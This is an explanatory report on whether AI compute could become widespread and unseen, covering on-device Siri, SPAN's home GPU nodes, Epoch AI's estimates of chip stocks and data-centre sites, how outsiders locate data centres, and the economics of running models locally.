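# AI compute as ambient infrastructure: what follows if AI hardware becomes as widespread and unseen as the internet

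## What would it mean for AI compute to be everywhere and unseen?

"Compute" usually means the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, or the specialised chips that supply it. The companies behind the leading systems keep most of those chips in very large buildings called data centres. As ambient infrastructure, the chips could spread through homes, offices, small sites and personal devices until they are as widespread as the internet and people think about them as little. That would matter to governments as well as users, because much AI policy assumes that somebody can find the chips.

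Apple's assistant Siri is a small-scale example of how this could look. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the version Apple presented in June 2026 as a three-tier design, in which an iPhone handles simple requests itself, passes harder ones to Apple's servers, and sends the hardest to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Users are not meant to be able to tell which tier produced an answer, according to smartmania.cz's *Apple odkryl karty*.

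SPAN, a Californian company, is testing cabinets of AI chips on the outside walls of houses. Cloud companies would use a network of these cabinets as they use an ordinary data centre, according to The MortgagePoint's *Nvidia, PulteGroup Helping a Startup Put Mini Data Centers on Homes* (2026). Nothing links the cabinets to Siri, but if they were combined, the reply to a question could come from the phone itself, a cabinet outside a neighbour's house or a data centre several states away, and it would look the same on the screen.

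### Units and terms

The word "compute" covers both capacity and use. *On Compute*, a 2014 essay about the term, distinguishes a machine's potential from the work it does. Researchers count that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A leading model of 2023 took around 10^25 FLOP to produce.

Capacity needs a different unit, because the world's AI chips differ so much in speed. Analysts commonly add up unlike hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The H100, released in 2022, is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI work runs. At best it performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 300 years for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand would need about twelve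 days, and longer in practice, because no cluster keeps every chip busy. *On Compute* recounts that Amazon once used a similar unit for its cloud customers, renting out processing in amounts equal to a modest 2007 processor, whatever machine did the work. The H100-equivalent leaves out how fast chips can exchange data with one another, which matters when the hardware is scattered.

Training produces a model by using data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. But a phone can run inference for a single request. According to smartmania.cz, the stronger of Apple's two on-device models has 20 billion parameters and uses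 between 1 and 4 billion of them for each request.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The hardware needed depends on the model's size. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, ranges from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest version takes up 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold, and the largest takes up 810 gigabytes.

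Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, holds 220,000 GPUs and has 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*.

### Three separate claims

The phrase "ambient infrastructure" combines three claims about AI hardware: that it is physically spread out, that its users do not notice it, and that the authorities cannot locate it. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

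Cloud computing is the clearest case of hardware that goes unnoticed even though it is concentrated and in plain view. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to ease the limits on its Claude models. Claude's users have no reason to think about the building, but the city taxes it. Tom's Hardware reported that about $3.26 million of the revenue would go to home repairs, neighbourhood clean-up and similar schemes nearby.

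Hardware can also be scattered without escaping its owners' notice. In the Folding@home project, volunteers lend their computers to run simulations of proteins. Kryś and colleagues note that the project drew on 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. The volunteers knew about it because they had chosen to take part. The machines were also not especially hard to trace, since a computer reveals a network address when it fetches work over the internet.

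Folding@home also shows why the number of places with computers is a poor measure of total compute. The project was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 operations a second, a rate that about a thousand H100s match on paper. The comparison is rough because the kinds of arithmetic differ, and Kryś and colleagues caution against applying the project's figure to AI. Still, a very large number of scattered machines may provide only a small fraction of the compute in one modern data centre.

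SPAN's cabinets are scattered too, but the company knows where each one is. It plans to have its software monitor the electricity available at each home and move computing work between cabinets when necessary, according to CBS News' *As massive data centers face opposition, could tiny ones move into Texas*. It could hardly do that without a list of addresses, which a government can demand from the company.

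AI hardware can be hidden from the authorities without being scattered or going unnoticed by the people who work with it. For example, a firm could install 5,000 smuggled chips in one rented warehouse and sign the electricity contract in the name of a textile business. At the ratio of power to chips in Colossus 1, the site would draw about 7 megawatts, which would not look strange for a factory. This example is invented, but nothing in it requires new technology.

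The claims are partly connected. A 300-megawatt building is hard to miss, while hardware that doesn't stand out like this leaves an inspector with more places to look. Scattered chips are therefore likely to be harder to find, but that doesn't mean nobody can find them.

### Where the idea of unseen infrastructure comes from

The best-known account of computers that people stop noticing is *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) by Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It begins, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." Weiser meant that they disappear psychologically, because people stop being aware of what they have learned well. Someone who glances at a street sign, for example, takes in the words without noticing that they are reading.

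Weiser's main example was the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Once motors were small and cheap, each machine could have its own, and later a single machine could contain many. Weiser counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids in the manual of an ordinary car, and observed that a driver could notice each one working but would gain nothing by it. He expected computers to spread in the same way, with hundreds in a room, some the size of a sticky note and some the size of a blackboard.

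In Weiser's vision, the hardware is widespread and nobody notices it, but it can still be located. He held that such computers "must know where they are", because a device that has a record of which room it is in can adapt its behaviour to the room. His examples included clip-on badges that let a building track its occupants, and he warned that hundreds of linked sensors in every room could serve a totalitarian state better than anything before them. The text that popularised the idea therefore combines invisibility to the user with unusually good tracking, and it does not support the argument that ambient compute would escape the authorities.

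The other source is the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, whose 1999 article *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* listed nine properties of infrastructure. Most of them come from *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), a study of a software system for a widely dispersed community of geneticists. The properties include that infrastructure sits inside other structures, doesn't have to be reassembled for each task, builds on what is already there, and becomes visible when it breaks, as a server does when it goes down or the power supply does in a blackout. An iPhone owner who loses the network connection might learn which requests leave the phone by seeing which ones stop working.

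Star's list describes a relation between a system and particular people. *Infrastructures as indicators* (2007) quotes her example of a railroad engineer, for whom the rails are "not infrastructure but topic". Likewise, a person who asks Siri a question doesn't notice the data centre that a technician works full time to cool. A household that hosts a cabinet of AI hardware on a wall walks past it every day, but the stranger whose request it processes never sees it.

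*The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016) presents the idea that breakdown makes infrastructure visible as a much-repeated claim that is open to dispute. Data centres give reason to doubt it, because they have become politically contentious while working as intended, when people living nearby object to them. Breakdown makes infrastructure visible to its users, but neighbours, tax collectors and grid operators may see it from the start. Users can sometimes look for themselves without a breakdown. For example, an iPhone owner can export a report of the requests that went to Apple's cloud, as SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* explains.

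AI may also fade from view less completely than other utilities. Star (1996) pointed out that information systems, unlike electricity or water, carry meaning as well as performing a technical function. Electricity is equally good whichever power station it comes from, but a small model on a phone may give a worse reply than a large one in a data centre, and a user may notice the difference without knowing why.

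### Distributed and decentralised training

The discussion so far mostly concerns inference, but training also raises the question of who controls machines spread across many places. Kryś and colleagues proposed separating two terms that people often use as synonyms, "distributed" and "decentralised". In their terms, distributed training uses several physically distant pools of compute coordinated by one central entity, while decentralised training uses pools contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. They map the possibilities on a grid of locations against parties, and give a real model for three of the four cells.

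| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect |

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, on GPUs on different continents that communicated over ordinary internet connections. Both had to cope with distance, but they are very different for a regulator. OpenAI is one company with a known address, while a network whose independent owners join and leave at will might have no one the regulator could contact.

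The definition and the grid do not quite match, though, because the definition depends on the absence of a coordinator, while the grid is based on the number of contributors. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors, yet Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training system was fully decentralised when they wrote. They note that control can remain central because a single server combines the work of all the machines, or because an organisation assigns tasks and monitors who is doing what. A project can give up one kind of control and keep the other. It seems better to treat decentralisation as a matter of degree, and to reserve the word for training on hardware from many independent parties with little or no central control.

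By that standard, SPAN's network would not count as decentralised even if it had thousands of hosts, because one company runs it. Its cabinets are also for inference rather than training. Decentralised training need not be secret. The grid records where machines are and who contributes them, but not whether an authority could find them.

### Signs that the change is under way

The share of AI capacity outside large sites is one measure to watch. It depends on the cut-off for "large" and on whether idle hardware counts. Phones and gaming computers hold a great many chips, but chips that do no AI work are only potential capacity, so the share of AI work done outside large sites may be more informative than the share of chips. Kryś and colleagues called for a precise estimate of what consumer GPUs and small clusters could supply together, but did not offer one.

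SPAN's plans give a rough idea of how far AI compute is from being everywhere. The company compares 8,000 cabinets to a 100-megawatt data centre, or 12.5 kilowatts per cabinet, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of Nvidia GPUs could soon appear outside ordinary American homes*. It aims for 80,000 cabinets by 2027, which would total one gigawatt. American data centres of all kinds used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, a figure cited in SPAN's announcement (SPAN, 2026), or about 21 gigawatts on average. If SPAN met its target, the cabinets would equal around 5 per cent of that 2024 level, and the industry has grown since. In 2026 the company was still testing in a limited number of homes.

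A second indicator is the size of the smallest site that can do useful work, given a fixed definition of "useful". A phone can already handle simple requests. Training a leading model in 2025 took a set of data centres that together drew more than 100 megawatts. If the smallest site that can match last year's best model keeps shrinking, but matching this year's best still takes a huge site, then AI is becoming ambient only for models some distance behind the frontier. Whether that is enough to worry a regulator depends on what last year's best model can do.

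The last measure is the share of chips whose location some authority knows. It is the most important of the three for policy and probably the hardest to interpret. A low figure might mean that chips are well hidden, or it might equally mean that no official has ever asked for a list. In the second case, a reporting rule could raise the figure within months even if no chips moved. Telling the two apart would require a count of the chips still missing after an authority has demanded operators' records and searched for the rest.

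## Where is AI compute today, and who can see it?

Nobody publishes a full register of the world's AI chips, so estimates of the total start from sales. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock that December at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centres each held about 300,000, under 2 per cent of the total.

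A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), puts cumulative sales higher, at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Timing probably explains most of the difference, because the same article gives about 16 million for the end of September. Chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay averages three months, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and if it averages six, about 12 million were.

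In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the cumulative total would have reached roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026 and would reach 50 million by the end of December. Both figures are extrapolations from sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, so they are much less certain than the 2025 total.

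### How good the count is

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how the institute estimates the number of chips sold by Nvidia, the largest seller. It splits Nvidia's AI hardware revenue among the different chip models and divides each model's share by its estimated price. The results can be checked against figures later given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper, which is close, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, which is about 15 per cent low. Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap, and Epoch AI suggests that it may have set its Blackwell prices too high or credited some of the revenue to the wrong generation.

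Other makers' chips are harder to count. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is least sure of its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, and most of its 90 per cent intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower one. Converting to H100-equivalents adds some error because it compares the peak speeds on data sheets. For example, a Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s regardless of how much useful work it does.

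The count also excludes phones, the graphics cards in gaming computers, the chips in self-driving cars and the products of smaller makers, because it covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers. Data-centre products have brought in more than 80 per cent of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, but gaming cards usually cost less per operation, so their share of capacity could be larger than their share of sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides the total among companies, also excludes makers' unsold stock and leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which inflates the count, but it expects the effect to be small because most of the chips are so new.

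These gaps matter more for this subject than their size suggests, because the count is least reliable for consumer hardware and undeclared stocks, which would be hardest for an authority to find. It is most reliable for expensive chips that a few public companies sell in bulk.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

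So the ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their location. A government with authority over those five companies could ask them for the records of most of the world's AI chips. An inspector would have to visit at least dozens of sites to see the same chips, because even the largest site holds only a few per cent of the total. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which country it is in. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership figures don't include the chips' locations, although Epoch began to estimate national shares from customs records in October 2026.

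The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used around 6 million, probably less than half of the AI compute in operation. The rest went to uses such as post and advertisement recommendations, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

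That may change. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their combined share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive calculation, and the two companies would have to keep raising the money for that growth.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* counts a group of buildings as one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator. In late 2026 these were the five that used the most power:

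| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the power. Colossus 2 alone exceeds the gigawatt that SPAN hopes to reach with 80,000 cabinets on the walls of houses. The order of the Epoch AI ranking changes quickly. An earlier edition had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

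A data centre's power draw is an imperfect guide to its computing capacity. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws about a quarter more power than OpenAI's site in Abilene but has a fifth less capacity, because its chips do less computation per watt. China's sites seem to be far smaller. A Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

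Epoch AI estimates that such sites cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every site, so this figure is a poor guide to what SpaceXAI paid. US spending on AI data centres and their hardware came to 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

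It is harder to say whether very large sites are gaining a larger share of the total, but the share of the largest site has probably held steady or risen slightly. Epoch AI found that the largest site's capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the compute that chip makers sell each quarter doubles every nine, which suggests a slow rise. Epoch AI's article of May 2026 puts the New Carlisle campus at around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of the chips then running. On the extrapolated totals above, Colossus 2 would hold 3 or 4 per cent of the world's compute in late 2026. The older figure of under 2 per cent for the largest site in late 2025 was probably too low, because it was based on an estimate of about 300,000 H100-equivalents for New Carlisle.

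No consistent data series covers large sites as a group. Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, and 99 sites with an estimated 46 per cent in December. Epoch was adding sites during those months, so the increase doesn't show that chips were moving into larger buildings. Still, none of these figures suggests that AI compute is dispersing, and its ownership has become more concentrated.

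### How outsiders find data centres

Analysts at Epoch AI usually start from a news report or a company announcement and then look for the data centre. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

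Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside or on the roof, where its fans are visible from above. Backup generators stand in rows alongside the building. A substation is normally nearby, because even a site that generates its own power almost always connects to the grid eventually.

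Official documents can provide details that the images can't. A developer normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give their number and size, along with the site's address and owner. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers also help. Some companies publish the details themselves. Crusoe, a developer of the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report.

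To get from a picture to a number of chips, the analysts first estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove, from the number and size of its fans and the space it takes up. Then they calculate:

- Computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment
- Number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × an allowance for the rest of the server and network)

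At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Their estimates of computing capacity are less certain, because they often don't know which chips are inside. They assume that the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier.

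Epoch AI's cooling method gave power estimates between 77 and 118 per cent of the other estimates available for comparison. Epoch had used the same comparisons to adjust the method, so estimates for new sites may not match as closely. Overall, Epoch estimates that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Errors can be larger if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

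Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. The database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It includes mostly American sites and, with some exceptions, only those that opened in 2024 or later, so compute can be missing from it without being hidden. Epoch AI also warns that many data centres under 100 megawatts may have gone unnoticed and could add up to a significant amount. Even some large buildings are hard to assess. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

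There is little independent checking. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its findings can differ from Epoch AI's. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

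### What each party can see

A cloud customer knows what it has rented and what it runs there. A small customer may know only which region the machines are in, while a company as large as OpenAI can state the total power capacity of its data centres, which it put at 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. But OpenAI doesn't control all the hardware that runs its models, because Microsoft also sells access to them from its own servers. Epoch AI estimates that this could add around 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute.

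The cloud provider knows much more about the hardware, including where its chips are and who pays for them, but not necessarily what a customer is computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would probably be difficult to work this out from outside signs such as power consumption if a well-resourced state was trying to disguise the work. A provider also can't see what the same customer runs on a rival's machines. When capacity is sublet, the company that owns the chips may not know who is using them. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

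Nvidia knows a lot about its largest buyers. Its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership. But chip makers often sell to firms that assemble servers and resell them. Unless the assembler reports back, the maker may not know who the final buyer is, let alone where the chips are. Smuggling is also hardest for the maker to notice after such sales, since the original sale may have been legal.

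An electricity utility can measure how much power a site draws and knows who signed the contract, but it can't tell from the meter whether the power is running AI chips, other computers or a furnace. Power that a site generates for itself doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

Of these parties, only the government of the country where the chips are located can require all the others to hand over their records. In practice, the information is often split between offices. A local authority may hold the building permit and an environmental agency the generator permit, and neither permit has to include the number of AI chips inside. Unless the government sets up a chip registry or requires reports, it may have legal access to nearly all the relevant records and still have no list of the chips. That access also ends at the border. When a Chinese company rents compute abroad, for instance,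 the chips it uses are outside China's jurisdiction.

Foreign governments mostly have to estimate a country's compute from outside, and such estimates can vary widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) suggests that the department may have counted only chips that China could make without imported parts. But a foreign government still can't tell how many chips it has failed to find unless it knows how many exist.

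Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments verifying an AI agreement track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas there are many buildings, and developers may be able to split a training run among many of them. Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites immediately, without new technology, if the host country let them in. They would also need production and sales records to compare with their count, because a visit to a declared site can't reveal chips kept elsewhere.

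## Which AI systems can run outside large data centres?

Most trained AI models could run outside a large data centre. A phone can hold a small model, and a good gaming computer can hold a medium-sized one. The largest open-weight models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but a machine with that much can fit under a desk. The reason to run a model on such devices is less clear, because a shared server can usually produce the same answer for much less money.

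### Memory and bandwidth

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and calculate with them, and it has to read them again for the next token. So the parameters must fit in memory, and the chip must be able to read them quickly. If each reading produces one token for one user, then:

- Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

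Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second.

People who run models at home often round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the model slightly less accurate. A model with 32 billion parameters then takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits in the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card released in 2025. The card must read every parameter to write each token, so its bandwidth of 1.79 terabytes a second limits it to at most about 110 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Real speeds are lower, partly because the card must also read its record of the conversation so far. The card can exceed this limit if a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its parameters.

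Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. At 4 bits it needs about 336 gigabytes of memory, ten times what the gaming card has, but it reads only 18.5 gigabytes per token. In 2025 Apple began selling a Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 0.82 terabytes a second. It could hold the whole model and write up to 44 tokens a second.

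Phones benefit from the same design. Apple's larger on-device model uses at most 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters for a request. At 4 bits per parameter, a phone with a memory bandwidth of 75 gigabytes a second could generate about 37 tokens a second using 4 billion parameters. If it had to use all 20 billion, it would generate seven or eight, which is close to the speed at which people read.

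### Why inference concentrates

A chip that serves one user leaves most of its calculating power unused. In the example of the 32-billion-parameter model, the RTX 5090 takes about 9 milliseconds to read the parameters. The calculation for one token needs about 64 billion operations, two per parameter, which the card can do in about 0.3 milliseconds, so it spends most of the time waiting for data.

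A server can use that time for other users. In a method called batching, the chip reads some of the parameters and applies them to many users' tokens before it reads the next part. On the figures above, the gaming card could write a token each for almost 30 users in the time it needs to write one token for one user. Its total output would rise from 112 tokens a second to more than 3,000, with little extra delay.

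Memory limits the size of the batch. The card keeps a separate record of each conversation, which takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token in a typical model of this size. A conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 2.6 gigabytes, and the gaming card has room for only six such records beside the model. Reading those six records also takes as long as reading the parameters, so batching helps most when conversations are short. Data-centre chips have more memory and can share a model between them, which lets a provider run much larger batches.

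Idle hours add to the difference. Suppose the gaming card costs $2,000 and lasts four years, or $1.37 a day. If its owner uses it at full speed for an hour a day, it generates about 400,000 tokens, at a hardware cost of $3.40 per million. If it served 29 short conversations at once around the clock, it would generate about 280 million tokens a day, at half a cent per million. No provider would reach that output, because demand varies and conversations get long. But a shared card that generated a tenth of that output would still be about 70 times cheaper per token than the private one.

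### Reasons to run a model locally

Someone who already owns the card for games pays only for the extra electricity, which is about 24 cents per million tokens at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is still more than the shared card needs, but it comes to about ten cents for an hour's use.

Privacy is another reason to run AI outside large data centres. If a model runs on a hospital's own computer, patients' records don't have to leave the building. The model also keeps working when the internet connection fails.

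A nearby machine can also respond sooner, but the time saved is small compared with the time a model takes to write its reply. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a 200-token reply takes nearly two seconds to write at the speeds above. Few people would notice the difference in a written chat, but it matters more for live translation, voice assistants and augmented reality, which need quick responses. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who studies computing close to users, expects nearby hardware to improve such services noticeably, according to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*.

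The last reason is electricity. Scientific American reports that in most of the United States, the substation upgrades for a 100-megawatt data centre now take four to seven years. Houses already have a grid connection, and most rarely use its full capacity.

### How far small hardware trails the best

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use could be longer. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged by about three months on average. A November 2024 Epoch AI study had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.

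These estimates are older than the leading models of 2026, so they are a guide to the usual lag but may be wrong about the current one. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If the best models start to improve faster, a model that stays nine months behind will fall further short of them.

Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, probably widen the gap. If a task requires 5 million tokens of output, a home card producing 100 tokens a second would need about 14 hours for one attempt. A company with a data centre could divide the task among many copies of the model, or run 50 attempts at once and keep the best. A home user could therefore have a model as good as last year's best and still get far less work out of it in a day than the company would.

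One person can reduce the idle computing capacity on a private card by running several agents at once, because together they fill a batch. The card must hold all the agents' records, however, and long tasks make those records large, so a card with 32 gigabytes soon runs out of room. For a regulator worried about misuse, a task that needs one good answer is therefore very different from one that needs thousands of agents.

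### SPAN's nodes on the walls of houses

SPAN's XFRA project is the most ambitious attempt to put data-centre hardware in homes. Each node is a box about the size of an air conditioner that contains 16 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and draws about 12.5 kilowatts at full power. With 96 gigabytes of memory per GPU, each house would have about 1.5 terabytes. Satyanarayanan told Scientific American that a language model of modest size could run on such a node. That seems cautious, since either of the node's two servers could hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter.

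The plan depends on houses having spare electrical capacity. Chris Lander, the vice president in charge of XFRA, says most newer American houses have a 200-amp connection but use only about 80 amps at their peak. If SPAN leaves another 40 amps as a buffer, 80 amps (19.2 kilowatts at 240 volts) remain for a node, which needs about 52 amps. SPAN's smart electrical panel, which measures and controls the power on each circuit, would keep the house's total use within the connection's limit.

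Rao and Lander (2026) write in *XFRA White Paper* that when a household needs more power than usual, the node first draws on a battery, and the panel may then slow the charging of an electric car. In a power cut, SPAN's software moves the work to other houses, shuts down the node and leaves the battery's remaining charge for the household. The speed of that handover matters because the 15-kilowatt-hour battery listed in SPAN's *Introducing XFRA* could run a node at full power for only about 70 minutes.

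Homeowners pay nothing for the equipment. According to Latitude Media, they pay SPAN $150 a month for electricity and internet access, and SPAN sells the computing power to cloud and AI companies. A node at full power uses about 9,100 kilowatt-hours a month. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical American household price, that electricity could cost SPAN around $1,550, or ten times the homeowner's fee. Large industrial customers pay roughly half as much per kilowatt-hour. ESS News' *Span and Nvidia to develop backyard AI data centers with batteries* reports that SPAN plans to start where household rates are low and that some utilities have asked it about special tariffs.

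Arch Rao, SPAN's chief executive, told Latitude Media that a 100-megawatt data centre takes three to five years to build and costs more than $15 million per megawatt. He said SPAN could install the same capacity at 8,000 new homes in about six months for $3 million per megawatt.

Rao's lower figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. It comes to $37,500 per house, which leaves about $2,300 for each GPU even if the battery, panel and cooling cost nothing. That is roughly the price of a gaming card, and the professional cards in SPAN's nodes cost several times as much. The $15 million figure probably leaves out the chips too, since it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12 million per megawatt for land, buildings and utilities. ESS News cites an Nvidia estimate of $50 million per megawatt for the whole cost of a data centre.

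If both kinds of site also needed $26 million of servers and networks per megawatt, as Epoch AI estimates for large data centres, SPAN's total would be $29 million per megawatt, compared with $41 million for a data centre. This would reduce the saving from 80 per cent to about 30 per cent. The saving could disappear if the home nodes stood idle more often or cost more to repair. Speed may be a bigger advantage for SPAN than cost, because a company earns nothing from a site if it has to wait four years for a grid connection.

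Paying customers have used SPAN's prototypes, but those ran on the company's own premises, according to Rao and Lander. Heise online's *AI computing power from the front yard* reported that SPAN had tested a node at only one house by spring 2026. *Startups are installing tiny data centers in people's homes* (Rogelberg, 2026) described prototypes in Northern California that July and a company forecast of one to two megawatts later in the year.

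Most of that would come from a pilot in 100 newly built homes, with 1,600 GPUs and about 1.2 megawatts. SPAN first planned the pilot for the third quarter of 2026, probably in Nevada or Arizona, and later for the autumn. SPAN's undated support page, *What is XFRA*, says the company is still working on it with builders. SPAN doesn't appear to have published any results, including how often the nodes have to shut down, how much work they do or what repairs cost.

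SPAN hopes to reach 80,000 nodes in 2027, which is 800 times the size of the pilot. PulteGroup, the builder working with SPAN, sells around 30,000 houses a year, so putting a node on every house it sells in a year would still leave SPAN well short of its target.

On paper, each of SPAN's GPUs has about half the computing power of an H100. The 80,000 nodes would therefore equal roughly 640,000 H100s, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. This comparison slightly understates SPAN's capacity, because its GPUs do better at the low-precision arithmetic common in inference.

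A shortage of suitable houses is unlikely to stop SPAN. Rogelberg reports a preliminary estimate by the physicist Robert Davies that only 30 to 40 per cent of homes could host a small data centre. Even 30 per cent of America's roughly 145 million homes would be more than 500 times the 80,000 that SPAN needs.

Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied data centres' energy use, told Scientific American that the benefits of running AI outside large data centres would have to outweigh the economies of scale of an ordinary data centre. He also doubts that the spare electrical capacity will last, because households are adding solar panels, electric heating and electric cars.

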